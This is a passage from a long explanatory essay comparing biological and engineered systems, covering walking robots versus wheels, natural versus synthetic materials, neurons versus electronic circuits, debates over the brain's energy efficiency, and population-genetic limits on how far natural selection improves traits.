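Control also greatly affects how much energy walking takes. *ECO* (2026) reports that a learned controller made a small humanoid called BRUCE walk at a similar speed to a standard controller, using about a sixth of the motor power. Legs can use very little energy if they are designed for little besides walking. *Zippy* (2025) cites a cost of transport of 0.19 for Ranger, a Cornell University robot without knees. That is lower than a person's, although it counts battery energy rather than fuel, and Ranger could walk only on smooth, level ground.

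Robots have improved faster in speed. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. In April, another humanoid had finished a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record (Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026)). But a cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds in 2012.

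The best evidence about wheels comes from adding them to something that otherwise walks. A cyclist uses the same muscles as a walker but only about a quarter of the energy per unit of weight and distance. In *X2-N*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a humanoid that can turn its feet into wheels, because rolling generally takes less energy than walking on flat, continuous ground. In *WaveForward*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fitted a four-legged robot with unpowered casters, like those on an office chair, and cut its energy use per unit of weight and distance by up to 89 per cent.

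Most of the difference in energy use between walking and rolling comes from the legs themselves, whether muscles or motors drive them. A walker's body falls slightly onto each new leg, and redirecting it upwards takes work at every step. A wheel keeps the body level. It also supports weight without using energy, whereas a muscle burns ATP just to keep a bent leg from folding.

### Why animals don't have wheels

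Wheels save a lot of energy, yet no animal has them. In a 1983 paper, *Why the Wheels Won't Go*, the biologist Michael LaBarbera argued that wheels are not much use where animals live. McCourt (1988), in *Why Don't Animals Have Wheels?*, summarises LaBarbera's reason as the vast difference between natural ground and a true road.

Small obstacles show why roads matter. To pull a wheel of radius r, carrying a weight W, over a step of height h takes a horizontal force of

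W × √(2rh − h²) / (r − h).

Pulling a wheel 2 centimetres in radius over a pebble 6 millimetres high takes a force equal to the whole load on the wheel. For a car wheel 30 centimetres in radius, the same pebble takes a fifth of the load. The force grows without limit as the obstacle's height approaches the wheel's radius. Most animals are small, so they would need small wheels, and ordinary ground is full of obstacles high enough to stop them. Soft ground hinders wheels of any size. A tyre's resistance is about 1 per cent of its load on tarmac but 20 to 30 per cent on loose sand, which is why cyclists get off and push.

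People have also given up wheels where roads were poor. In a 1981 essay, Stephen Jay Gould retold the historian Richard Bulliet's account of how pack camels replaced carts across much of the Middle East for more than a thousand years. The camels were cheaper and did not need roads.

A lack of roads can't be the whole explanation for why animals don't have wheels, because some live on hard, flat surfaces and others, such as leafcutter ants, clear trails but still walk on them. LaBarbera replied that organisms do use rotation wherever it is practical. Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature* gives the example of *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, a small crustacean from the Pacific coast of Panama whose legs are too short for walking on land. When waves strand it on a beach, it somersaults backwards, rolling like a wheel for nearly half of each somersault. Its whole body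 turns, so it avoids the difficulty of a wheel on an axle.

Gould thought animals could not have wheels because a wheel has to turn freely, and any blood vessel or nerve that crossed the joint would twist until it broke. Science Musings (1993) called this too pessimistic, because electric motors pass current to a spinning rotor through sliding contacts, and some chemical reactors pass coolant to a turning axle through pressurised seals. A wheel might not even need blood or nerves once it had grown. A deer's antlers grow with a blood supply and then die, and the deer fights with the dead bone. A wheel could in principle grow and die in the same way, although nothing would then repair the wear on its bearing.

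A wheel would be harder to evolve than to operate. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, or at least does little harm, at the time. An eye can improve gradually because even a patch of light-sensitive cells is useful. A limb that twists a little further than usual may also be useful, but it gains none of the benefits of rolling until it can turn all the way round. By then it must have lost the muscles, nerves and vessels that made it a good limb.

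Bacteria avoid all three problems. The motors that turn *E. coli*'s flagella are about 50 nanometres wide and spin hundreds of times a second. The cell swims in water, so it needs no road. The filament is a hollow tube of protein without blood or nerves, and the cell extends it by sending new protein up the middle to the tip. At this scale, diffusion brings the motor what it needs. It is also easier to imagine useful intermediate stages in the motor's evolution, because the proteins that drive it are related to others that power transport through bacterial membranes. ATP synthase, another rotary machine, is smaller still. Evolution has therefore produced free rotation, but apparently only in parts that can work without vessels to supply them.

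### Silk, bone, shell and wood

A fair comparison of materials must account for weight and the kind of load. Strength is the force per unit of area that breaks a material, stiffness is its resistance to stretching, and toughness is the energy it absorbs before it breaks. The table shows widely used measurements that John Gosline and colleagues published in 1999, divided by density and scaled so that high-tensile steel equals 1.

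| Material | Strength | Stiffness | Energy to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tensile steel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aramid fibre (Kevlar) | 13 | 3.5 | 45 |
| Carbon fibre | 12 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Nylon fibre | 4 | 0.2 | 91 |
| Spider dragline silk | 4 | 0.3 | 160 |
| Tendon | 0.7 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Bone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 |

Weight for weight, silk is stronger than steel, but aramid is about three times stronger than silk and carbon fibre is more than 20 times stiffer. Silk beats all three only in the energy it absorbs, because it stretches by about a quarter before it breaks. This suits a web that has to stop a flying insect. Nylon, a synthetic that also stretches, comes closest to matching silk, absorbing more than half as much energy. In 2003 Alan Dalton and colleagues spun carbon-nanotube fibres that absorbed more than four times as much energy per kilogram as the silk in the table.

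Steel does badly in the last column because a high-tensile wire hardly stretches. But it resists the growth of a crack, which is another meaning of toughness, better than both bone and nacre, the shiny lining of some shells. Nacre is still impressive, given that about 95 per cent of it is a form of calcium carbonate as brittle as chalk. The mineral forms flat tablets with thin layers of protein between them. A crack has to wind around the tablets and pull them apart, which by one often-quoted measurement takes 3,000 times as much energy as cracking the mineral alone.

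Wood competes with the best engineered materials when the job is to resist bending. Suppose a beam has a square cross-section of width b. Its stiffness is proportional to Eb⁴, where E is the stiffness of the material, and its mass is proportional to ρb², where ρ is the density. For a beam of a given length and stiffness,

mass ∝ ρ/√E.

Low density helps more than high stiffness in making a stiff beam light. Softwood is about one-eighteenth as stiff as steel along the grain, but only about one-sixteenth as dense. A softwood beam as stiff as a steel one is about twice as thick and weighs about a quarter as much, almost the same as an equally stiff beam of carbon fibre set in resin. Ulrike Wegst and Michael Ashby used measures of this kind to compare natural materials in 2004. Gibson, Ashby and colleagues (1995) had ranked woods, palms and bamboo among the most efficient materials for beams,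 plates and columns. They attributed this to a structure of hollow cells with fibre-reinforced walls.

None of these materials is near the physical limit for strength, which depends on the bonds between atoms. In 2008 Changgu Lee and colleagues measured the strength of a flawless sheet of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Weight for weight, it was about 20 times stronger than aramid and 70 times stronger than silk. Larger pieces of any material are far weaker than this sheet because they contain flaws.

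### Testing the reasons for engineering's lead

Organisms have to build themselves in water at close to the temperature of their surroundings, whereas engineers can use furnaces. This explanation fits steel and carbon fibre well, since both are made at temperatures above 1,000°C. It fits aramid less well, because manufacturers spin aramid at about 80°C, a temperature at which some bacteria thrive. But they spin it from concentrated sulphuric acid, which would destroy any cell, so the need to work in water can restrict organisms as much as temperature does. Even so, organisms can make very strong materials in cold water. In 2015 Asa Barber and colleagues measured a strength of 3 to 6.5 gigapascals in limpet teeth, about the same as carbon fibre. Their samples were less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, though, and small samples tend to be stronger because they contain fewer flaws.

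Rare elements explain less of the difference between motors and muscles than we might expect. The strongest magnets in car motors contain rare-earth metals, but the motor Heptinstall describes needs less of them because it spins faster, and some cars have motors with no permanent magnets at all. YASA describes its record motor as free of exotic materials, although this may not exclude rare earths. Motors do need solid metal to carry current and magnetism. Organisms contain iron and copper, but no animal is known to grow metal wires.

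Body fat holds almost as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel, so the fuel doesn't explain the gap either. A turbine produces more power because it burns fuel almost instantly at well over 1,000°C, while a cell has to oxidise fat more slowly, in many small steps at body temperature. Even with an hour's fuel included in its weight, the helicopter turbine delivers about 2,400 watts per kilogram, nearly 50 times as much as the biceps.

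The electric motor loses almost all of its lead in the same test, because running YASA's motor for an hour at 375 kilowatts would take nearly two tonnes of car batteries. The motor and batteries together would deliver about 200 watts per kilogram, only four times as much as the biceps. For an hour's work, the biceps needs about 20 grams of fat per kilogram of muscle.

Growing while in use seems to be a serious handicap. Silk and tendon are both protein fibres that animals make in water, but silk is about seven times stronger. A spider makes silk in a gland and uses it only once it is finished. A tendon has to lengthen as the animal grows while still carrying its load, and it contains living cells that maintain it. The proteins also differ, so growth may not explain the whole gap. In return, tendons, muscles and bones heal, and muscles adapt to the work they do, whereas a worn motor needs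 someone to repair it.

Organisms also have to reproduce, but this restricts the species more than each individual. Worker bees normally leave reproduction to the queen, yet their muscles still run on ordinary myosin because those muscles grow from the same genes and by the same process as the queen's.

Finally, engineers can discard a design and start again. For the coils of NIO's motor, the team first tried flipping 12 stiff copper wires, each 5 metres long, over at every bend. This stretched the wires and damaged their insulation, so the team designed a flat coil instead, and the machines now put 24 bends in all 12 wires at once. The motor never has to run while it is half built, but a lineage of animals can't go without muscles for a few generations while something better evolves.

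## Neurons and electronic circuits as signalling hardware

Electric motors get their advantage over muscles from speed, and electronic circuits have a much larger speed advantage over neurons. A neuron sends spikes along a fibre called an axon, and a synapse at the far end passes the signal to the next cell. In the table, the figures for conduction and signalling rate come from Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), and those for failed releases come from *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration*. The rest are typical values.

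| | Neurons | Electronic circuits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest conduction | 100 metres a second | about 150 million metres a second | 1.5 million |
| Fastest signalling rate | about 1,000 spikes a second | about 1 billion cycles a second | 1 million |
| Timing precision | about 1 millisecond | about 1 picosecond | 1 billion |
| Signals that fail | 50 to 75% | at most 1 in a trillion | at least 500 billion |

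Most neurons are slower than the table suggests. The thinnest axons conduct at about 1 metre a second or less, and neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire only a few times a second on average. Many neurons working together can time signals much more precisely. People can locate a sound from a difference of about 10 microseconds in arrival time between their ears, which cuts the ratio for timing to 10 million.

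The failures at synapses may do little harm, whereas one wrong bit can crash a computer program. A neuron in the cortex receives signals from about 10,000 others, and each spike carries about 2 bits. If every neuron fires four times a second, the cell receives about 80,000 bits a second, but its own spikes can carry only about 8. It has to discard nearly all of its input anyway, and each failed release of neurotransmitter saves energy.

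### Why neurons are slow

The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 60 millivolts lower than outside. A spike starts when channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in, which raises the voltage. Potassium ions then flow out and lower it. The channels need about a millisecond to open, close and recover, so few neurons can fire more than 1,000 times a second.

An axon also conducts electricity very badly, because the salty fluid inside it has about 60 million times the resistance of copper. One millimetre of an axon 1 micrometre wide has a resistance of more than a billion ohms, compared with about 20 ohms for a copper wire of the same size. Current also leaks out through the membrane, so a small voltage fades to about a third of its strength within half a millimetre. Each stretch of axon therefore has to open its own channels and regenerate the spike.

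A wider axon has less resistance, so it conducts faster, but in a bare axon the speed rises only with the square root of the width. The squid's giant axon, which triggers its escape, is about half a millimetre wide and conducts at about 25 metres a second, so it would have to be about 8 millimetres wide to reach 100 metres a second. Vertebrates instead insulate axons with a fatty material called myelin. Supporting cells wrap the myelin around the axon, which rebuilds the spike only at small gaps in the wrapping. Speed then rises in direct proportion to width, and an axon about 17 micrometres wide, including its myelin, can reach 100 metres a second.

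Even insulated axons take up a lot of space. The optic nerve has about a million axons. If they all conducted at 100 metres a second, the nerve would be about 17 millimetres across with myelin and 8 metres across without it. The real nerve is only a few millimetres wide because most of its axons are thin and slow. Doubling the speed of a myelinated axon requires four times the cross-sectional area, and thicker axons push neurons further apart, so signals have to travel further. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that brains probably sacrifice some computing power to save space and biochemical resources.

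Synapses add a further delay. At a chemical synapse, the arriving spike makes the axon release transmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and open channels in the next cell. This takes about half a millisecond or more. Some neurons have faster electrical synapses, which let ions flow directly from cell to cell. But the physicist Jess Riedel points out in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that electrical synapses cannot amplify a signal. Chemical synapses can amplify signals, and their strength is much easier to change, which makes them better suited to learning.

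### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour carries very little information, even by the standards of neurons. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist makes 10 keystrokes a second, and each letter of ordinary English carries about 1 bit, so typing conveys about 10 bits a second. One record holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorised the scrambled cube in about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. Memory champions manage about 5 bits a second with strings of binary digits and 18 with packs of cards. Rates for the tasks the paper lists range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading and recognising objects near the top.

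Behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the cones in one eye can transmit more than a billion, about 100 million times as much. Zheng and Meister consider this gap unexplained. Slow neurons can't be the whole reason, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second.

The estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of pressing a key slightly harder, which adds no bits because the text stays the same. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore measures people's choices but not most of the processing behind them. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so each bit of behaviour takes about 2 joules, or nearly 10²¹ times the Landauer limit. That ratio is a poor guide to the neurons' efficiency, because most of the energy goes to processing that the estimate leaves out, such as seeing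 the page and maintaining posture.

### The energy of one synaptic event

A better unit is the release of one vesicle, a packet of several thousand transmitter molecules. BioNumbers' *The sum of energy expended per vesicle of glutamate released* gives the total energy as 164,000 ATP molecules, for the brain's most common transmitter. Most of this, about 137,000 according to BioNumbers' *Number of ATP to be hydrolyzed for reversing the ion movements*, goes on reversing the ion flows that the transmitter sets off in the receiving cell. Each ATP supplies about 20 kT, so the event uses

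164,000 × 20 kT ≈ 3.3 million kT,

and dividing by kT ln 2 gives about 4.7 million. One synaptic event uses as much energy as erasing 4.7 million bits at the Landauer limit.

We can check the ATP count against the energy use of the whole cortex. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that an average synapse in a primate's cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second. If a neuron fires four times a second and each of its synapses releases a vesicle on a quarter to half of those spikes, each synapse releases one to two vesicles a second. That would take 164,000 to 328,000 ATP molecules a second, which is about the same.

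Spikes waste much less energy when measured against the minimum their mechanism needs. Changing a membrane's voltage takes a minimum amount of sodium. The squid's giant axon lets in four times that amount, because sodium flowing in and potassium flowing out partly cancel each other. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, cite measurements showing that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 24 per cent more than the minimum. Spikes in these neurons are therefore close to the limit set by their mechanism, although the brain as a whole uses far more energy than the Landauer limit. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell estimate that spikes use 21 per cent of the cortex's signalling energy, while the receptors that respond to transmitters use 50 per cent.

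### The case that the brain is near a practical limit

Cannell argues that the brain makes close to the best possible trade-off between energy, size and speed. He compares it with what a practical computer could do on about 10 watts, his figure for the brain, rather than with one ideal bit erasure, which he considers the wrong standard.

His argument starts with reliability. Heat can flip a switch if its energy barrier is too low. A barrier equal to the Landauer limit, 0.69 kT, gives an error half the time, which makes the switch useless. Cutting errors to one in 10¹⁷ takes a barrier of about 39 kT, or 56 times the limit.

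Cannell also treats a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. He assumes that the more precise synapses work to 8 bits, or 256 levels. Because the number of ions varies randomly, telling 256 levels apart takes roughly 256², or 65,000, ions. He estimates that one multiplication takes about 230,000 kT of energy. A real synaptic event uses about 14 times as much.

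Wiring adds to the minimum energy needed. Cannell models a wire as a chain of tiny devices, each about a nanometre long, that must all lose energy to pass a bit along. By this estimate, the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its synapses need about the same. The brain's actual energy use would then be one or two orders of magnitude above the practical minimum.

Cannell also uses energy limits to explain why the brain is slow. If each operation already uses nearly as little energy as possible, a brain that ran a thousand times faster would need about 10,000 watts, and the head could not get rid of the heat. He thinks a large, slow memory is a better use of 10 watts than a small, fast one.

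### What the critics dispute

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, argues that all these extra requirements come from particular ways of building a computer. A machine could recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, so even very reliable erasure needs to lose only kT ln 2. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with analogue signals. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle erase only the 16 input bits, which takes 11 kT.

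Reaching 11 kT would require reversible computing, which avoids erasing intermediate results. An ordinary digital multiplier erases bits at hundreds of points. Cannell answered that his claim covers only conventional computers, which, like brains, erase bits at every step, and conceded that he should have said so from the start. He doubts that reversible computers will ever be practical. DaemonicSigil's reply had already argued that this defence changes the subject from the laws of thermodynamics to what engineers can build.

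In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he could not see how the brain could be within three orders of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit. He pointed out that a synapse uses about 10,000 transmitter molecules to pass on a spike and then has to take them back up, while thousands of ions cross the membrane and the cell pumps them out again, and that all of these steps are irreversible. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores and adjusts the strength of the connection, and that precision takes many particles. Yudkowsky answered that this did not explain why the synapse needs 10,000 molecules.

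Cannell's minimum depends heavily on how precise a synapse is, because each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels and quadruples the number of particles needed. He bases his figure of 8 bits partly on artificial neural networks, but he also cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Five bits would cut his minimum by a factor of 64. He expects a minority of very precise synapses to dominate the total, so the average minimum would fall by less. But a synapse that gives no response to at least half of the spikes it receives can hardly deliver a number accurate to one part in 256 each time. It could reach that precision by averaging over many spikes, which would take more time and energy.

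| Assumed task | Minimum energy | Energy of a real synaptic event, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue multiplication to 8 bits | 230,000 kT | 14 |
| Analogue multiplication to 5 bits | 3,600 kT | 900 |
| Digital multiplication to 8 bits, erasing only the inputs | 11 kT | 300,000 |
| Erasing one bit | 0.69 kT | 4.7 million |

The two sides therefore disagree less about physics than about what to hold fixed. The brain is near a limit if we assume conventional computing, high-precision analogue synapses and the brain's existing wiring. Without those assumptions, it falls short by five or six orders of magnitude. Like the compound eye, it is excellent for its architecture but far from what physics allows. Cannell's figure for wiring also assumes the existing wire lengths, so it can't show whether the layout wastes wire.

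Riedel thinks the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near the Landauer limit, partly because most activity in a cell, such as maintenance, produces heat without computing anything. Riedel adds that no useful, large-scale computer comes close either. Approaching the limit seems to be an extraordinarily hard engineering problem, and Riedel sees no reason to assume that brains have solved it. Riedel's argument is compatible with a weaker version of Cannell's view, in which the brain is far from the physical limit but hard to beat in practice.

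A few papers put the brain at or near the Landauer limit, but they count operations in unusual ways. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts single events in the gates of ion channels as logical operations, which gives the cortex more than 10²¹ operations a second. Many channels have to open to produce one spike, so most of these operations are redundant. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, get an efficiency of 79 per cent by counting the firing patterns that a simulated network could produce. This does not show that a brain uses them all. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) find one aspect of computation near the limit, but they treat communication separately and attribute 99.998 per cent of the energy to it.

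### Operations per joule

We know the brain's power use fairly well, but not how many operations it performs. Cannell estimates 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, based on the number of synapses and how often they are active. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second as a plausible range for matching the brain's abilities. The chip figures below are approximate maximum ratings.

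| | Operations per second | Watts | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10¹³ | 20 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Brain, Cannell's estimate | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 20 | 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 20 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Nvidia B200 chip (2024), 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10¹² |
| Nvidia Rubin chip (2026), 4-bit | 5 × 10¹⁶ | about 2,000 | 2.5 × 10¹³ |

With Cannell's estimate, the brain and the newest chips are about equally energy-efficient. Across the full range of estimates, the brain could be anywhere from 50 times less efficient than the Rubin chip to 200 times more efficient. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains by far the most energy-efficient computers known. But they say we may not know exactly how efficient the brain is until neuroscientists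 agree on a biological equivalent of a computer's arithmetic operation.

Chips rarely reach their maximum ratings because they also have to fetch data from memory, whereas a synapse stores the strength of its connection where it uses it. Cannell calculates that a chip running a network the size of the brain would need about 300,000 watts just to read every connection from memory 100 times a second. A chip can reduce this by using each fetched value many times, for example by serving many users at once, so its disadvantage relative to the brain depends heavily on the task.

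The energy the brain needs for a particular task is also hard to define. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025), a brain working on a task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than a brain at rest. An hour of chess therefore takes 20 watt-hours or 1 watt-hour, depending on whether we include the energy the player's brain would have used at rest.

### What the hardware leaves open

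Even an exact figure for operations per joule would not show how well the brain learns. The energy needed to learn something is

energy per operation × operations per example × number of examples.

Hardware efficiency determines only the first of these. The other two depend mostly on the learning algorithm and can change a great deal while the hardware stays the same. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI compared programs that recognise objects in photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of operations needed to train a program to the standard of the best one from 2012 fell by a factor of 44, because researchers found better designs and training methods.

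The brain's hardware rules out some algorithms. A person can recognise an object and respond in about half a second. Each neuron needs several milliseconds to respond to the one before it, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row and has to do most of its work in parallel. But a huge number of learning algorithms would fit that restriction, and some of them would learn much better than others.

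Cannell argues that the efficiency of the hardware is still indirect evidence about the algorithm, because the same evolutionary process shaped both over the same period. But saving energy and learning well are different goals, which weakens this inference. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, estimates that the chemical changes behind learning use only 4 to 11 per cent as much energy as synaptic transmission when neurons fire slowly. Selection for low energy use would therefore act mainly on signalling. An animal that needed ten times as much practice to learn a skill might use almost the same power as a faster learner, so the brain's energy use would reveal very little about its learning algorithm.

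## When natural selection brings a trait to its physical limit

Natural selection improves a trait only as far as the improvement helps organisms leave more offspring, so selection for low energy use may do little to improve how a brain learns. A trait is most likely to approach its physical limit if its performance strongly affects survival, its task stays the same for a long time, small changes each bring a gain, few other functions compete with it, and the population is large. Biologists can ask whether these conditions hold for any trait, including the ability to learn, though some are much easier to check than others.

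### How a useful mutation spreads

A mutation that improves a trait starts in a single individual, which may die young through bad luck. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a textbook chapter, gives the chance that the mutation eventually spreads to the whole population as about

2s × Ne/N.

Here s is the fraction by which the mutation raises fitness (the expected number of surviving offspring) and N is the number of individuals. Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance changes gene frequencies as much as it does in the real one. Ne is usually smaller than N, so a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has at most about a 2 per cent chance of spreading. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.001 per cent has at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance. Selection therefore improves traits much faster when they make a large difference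 to survival.

Small advantages also spread slowly. In organisms with one copy of each gene, such as bacteria, a successful mutation with advantage s takes about (2/s) × ln N generations to spread through a population of size N. In a population of a million, that is 2,800 generations for a 1 per cent advantage and 2.8 million for a 0.001 per cent advantage. The last small improvements to a trait can therefore spread only if the trait's task stays the same for a very long time.

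The task often changes before a trait reaches its physical limit. In *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (2025), Siliang Song and colleagues estimate that about 1 per cent of the mutations that alter a protein are beneficial in a given environment. They argue that few of these spread, because the environment changes first and beneficial mutations then tend to become harmful. A population also lags behind the best design when that design keeps shifting, and *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014) treats the fitness lost to this lag as a separate burden of adapting.

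### The drift barrier

In a small population, chance can easily remove a slightly useful mutation or spread a slightly harmful one. Selection has almost no effect on mutations whose selection coefficient, s, is far below 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) describes the resulting drift barrier, the point at which further improvements are too slight for selection to overcome chance.

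Suppose that fitness depends on a trait's performance, x, as

fitness = x/(x + K),

where K is the performance that gives half the maximum benefit. A 1 per cent improvement in performance then raises fitness by a fraction

s ≈ 0.01 × K/(x + K).

| Performance | Fitness, as a share of the maximum | Gain in fitness from a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10K | 91% | 0.09% |
| 200K | 99.5% | 0.005% |
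| 1,000,000K | 99.9999% | 0.000001% |

In diploids such as humans, which have two copies of each gene, chance outweighs selection when s falls below about 1/(2Ne). If Ne is 10,000, this threshold is 0.005 per cent, so the trait stops improving near 200K. For haploids the threshold is about 1/Ne. If Ne is 100 million, the trait can improve until it reaches about 1,000,000K.

If the physical limit on performance is no more than 100K, both populations can reach it. If the limit is 10,000K, the large population can still reach it, but the small one stops at a fiftieth of that performance. Its fitness there is only 0.5 per cent lower than it would be at the limit.

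The example assumes that each mutation changes performance by 1 per cent, that better performance has no drawbacks, that useful mutations arise as often as harmful ones, and that each mutation spreads independently of the others. It also treats the barrier as sharp, although selection's influence fades gradually. Hartl, Dykhuizen and Dean (1985) put the threshold at 1/(4Ne), which would move the small population's barrier from 200K to 400K. Mutations that improved performance by 10 per cent would move it from 200K to about 1,800K.

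The shape of the benefit curve matters even more. In one of Lynch's models, fitness levels off faster than in the example and mutations tend to reduce performance. A thousandfold increase in Ne then raises performance only about fivefold, compared with a thousandfold in the example.

Bacteria also gain less from their numbers because they mostly reproduce without sex. Useful mutations that arise in different cells cannot easily combine, so their lineages compete, and harmful mutations spread along with useful ones in the same genome. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, once this interference is common, the rate of adaptation may rise only with the logarithm of the population size. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, found that interference can greatly reduce Ne when many linked sites affect a trait and mutations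 mostly push it one way. Melissa and Desai (2023), in *A dynamical limit to evolutionary adaptation*, calculate the conditions under which harmful mutations accumulate fast enough to reduce fitness. The figure of 100 million may also be too high for many bacteria, since Borges (2025), in *The rarity of mutations and the inflation of bacterial effective population sizes*, argues that such estimates are inflated.

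### Evidence that population size matters

The best evidence for a drift barrier comes from mutation rates. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favours copying DNA more accurately, but each improvement prevents fewer mutations than the last. Lynch reports that mutation rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to Ne over a thousandfold range. *Wanted*, a 2026 paper on random variation in biology, reports that this relationship accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in mutation rates.

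The pattern is less clear among animals. In *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) find that animals' mutation rates per generation all lie between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per letter of DNA, although their generation times vary a thousandfold. One possible reason is that a faulty DNA-repair gene does more damage in an animal that takes longer to reproduce, so selection against the gene would be stronger. Long-lived species also usually have a small Ne, which strengthens the effect of chance, so the two effects could offset each other.

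Population size also affects fitness in laboratory experiments. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, kept some populations of a virus so small that chance overwhelmed selection. The fitness of these populations fell and then levelled off, mainly because beneficial mutations became much more common as fitness declined.

Enzymes fit the simple example poorly. Ne ranges from about 10,000 to a billion across species, so bacterial enzymes should be thousands of times better than those of large animals. Lynch reports that bacterial enzymes are only slightly better than those of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Population size probably matters for enzymes, but either the benefit of a faster enzyme must level off much more abruptly than x/(x + K), or something else must stop the improvement first.

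### Why enzymes evolve towards a plateau

Hartl and colleagues explained why selection should carry enzymes onto the flat part of the benefit curve. An enzyme usually works in a chain of reactions, and a slow enzyme holds up the whole chain. Speeding it up helps a lot at first, but other enzymes then become the bottleneck and further gains shrink. Eventually selection has improved the enzyme so much that new mutations in it are nearly neutral, and chance decides which of them spread.

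*Modeling genome-wide enzyme evolution predicts strong epistasis underlying catalytic turnover rates* reports the same effect in a simulation of *E. coli*'s metabolism. Growth levelled off at about 0.5 per hour, even though the simulation set no physical limit on the speed of most enzymes. The same improvement in one enzyme added less to growth when mutations in others had already made the cell grow faster.

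In *Pervasive Cryptic Epistasis in Molecular Evolution*, Lunzer, Golding and Dean (2010) studied how fitness depends on the performance of IMDH, an enzyme *E. coli* uses to make the amino acid leucine. They fitted x/(x + K) to measurements of fitness and found that the natural enzyme's performance, x, was about 3,100K. Halving it would reduce fitness by only about 0.03 per cent.

*E. coli*'s IMDH is therefore far onto the plateau, but well short of the drift barrier in the worked example. A 1 per cent improvement would add about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to fitness, roughly 300 times the threshold for a haploid population of 100 million. One of the 168 mutations the group tested raised performance by more than 15 per cent, so improvement was also possible. The most likely reason selection has not improved the enzyme further is that the laboratory curve exaggerates the benefit. The cells in the experiment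 were starved of glucose and had to make their own leucine, whereas wild bacteria can usually find leucine in their surroundings.

Evolution experiments also support the idea of a plateau. In *Protein Homeostasis Imposes a Barrier on Functional Integration of Horizontally Transferred Genes*, researchers gave *E. coli* other bacteria's versions of DHFR, another essential enzyme, and let the strains evolve. Strains with less total DHFR activity than ordinary *E. coli* were less fit, but those with more were not clearly fitter.

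A cell can also get more activity by making more copies of an enzyme, but that uses protein it could have put to other uses. Suppose that each unit of performance lowers fitness by c. The best performance is then

x = √(K/c) − K.

If an amount K of performance reduces fitness by 0.01 per cent, the best level is 99K, and a larger population would not evolve past it. Erez Dekel and Uri Alon tested this kind of reasoning with the proteins that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose. They measured the harm and benefit of making the proteins and predicted the best amount for several concentrations of lactose. According to *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States*, the bacteria evolved to the predicted levels within 300 to 500 generations, and lost the activity completely when there was no lactose. Selection can thus find the best amount quickly when the harm and benefit are large and the cell only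 has to adjust an amount.

### When single steps do not help

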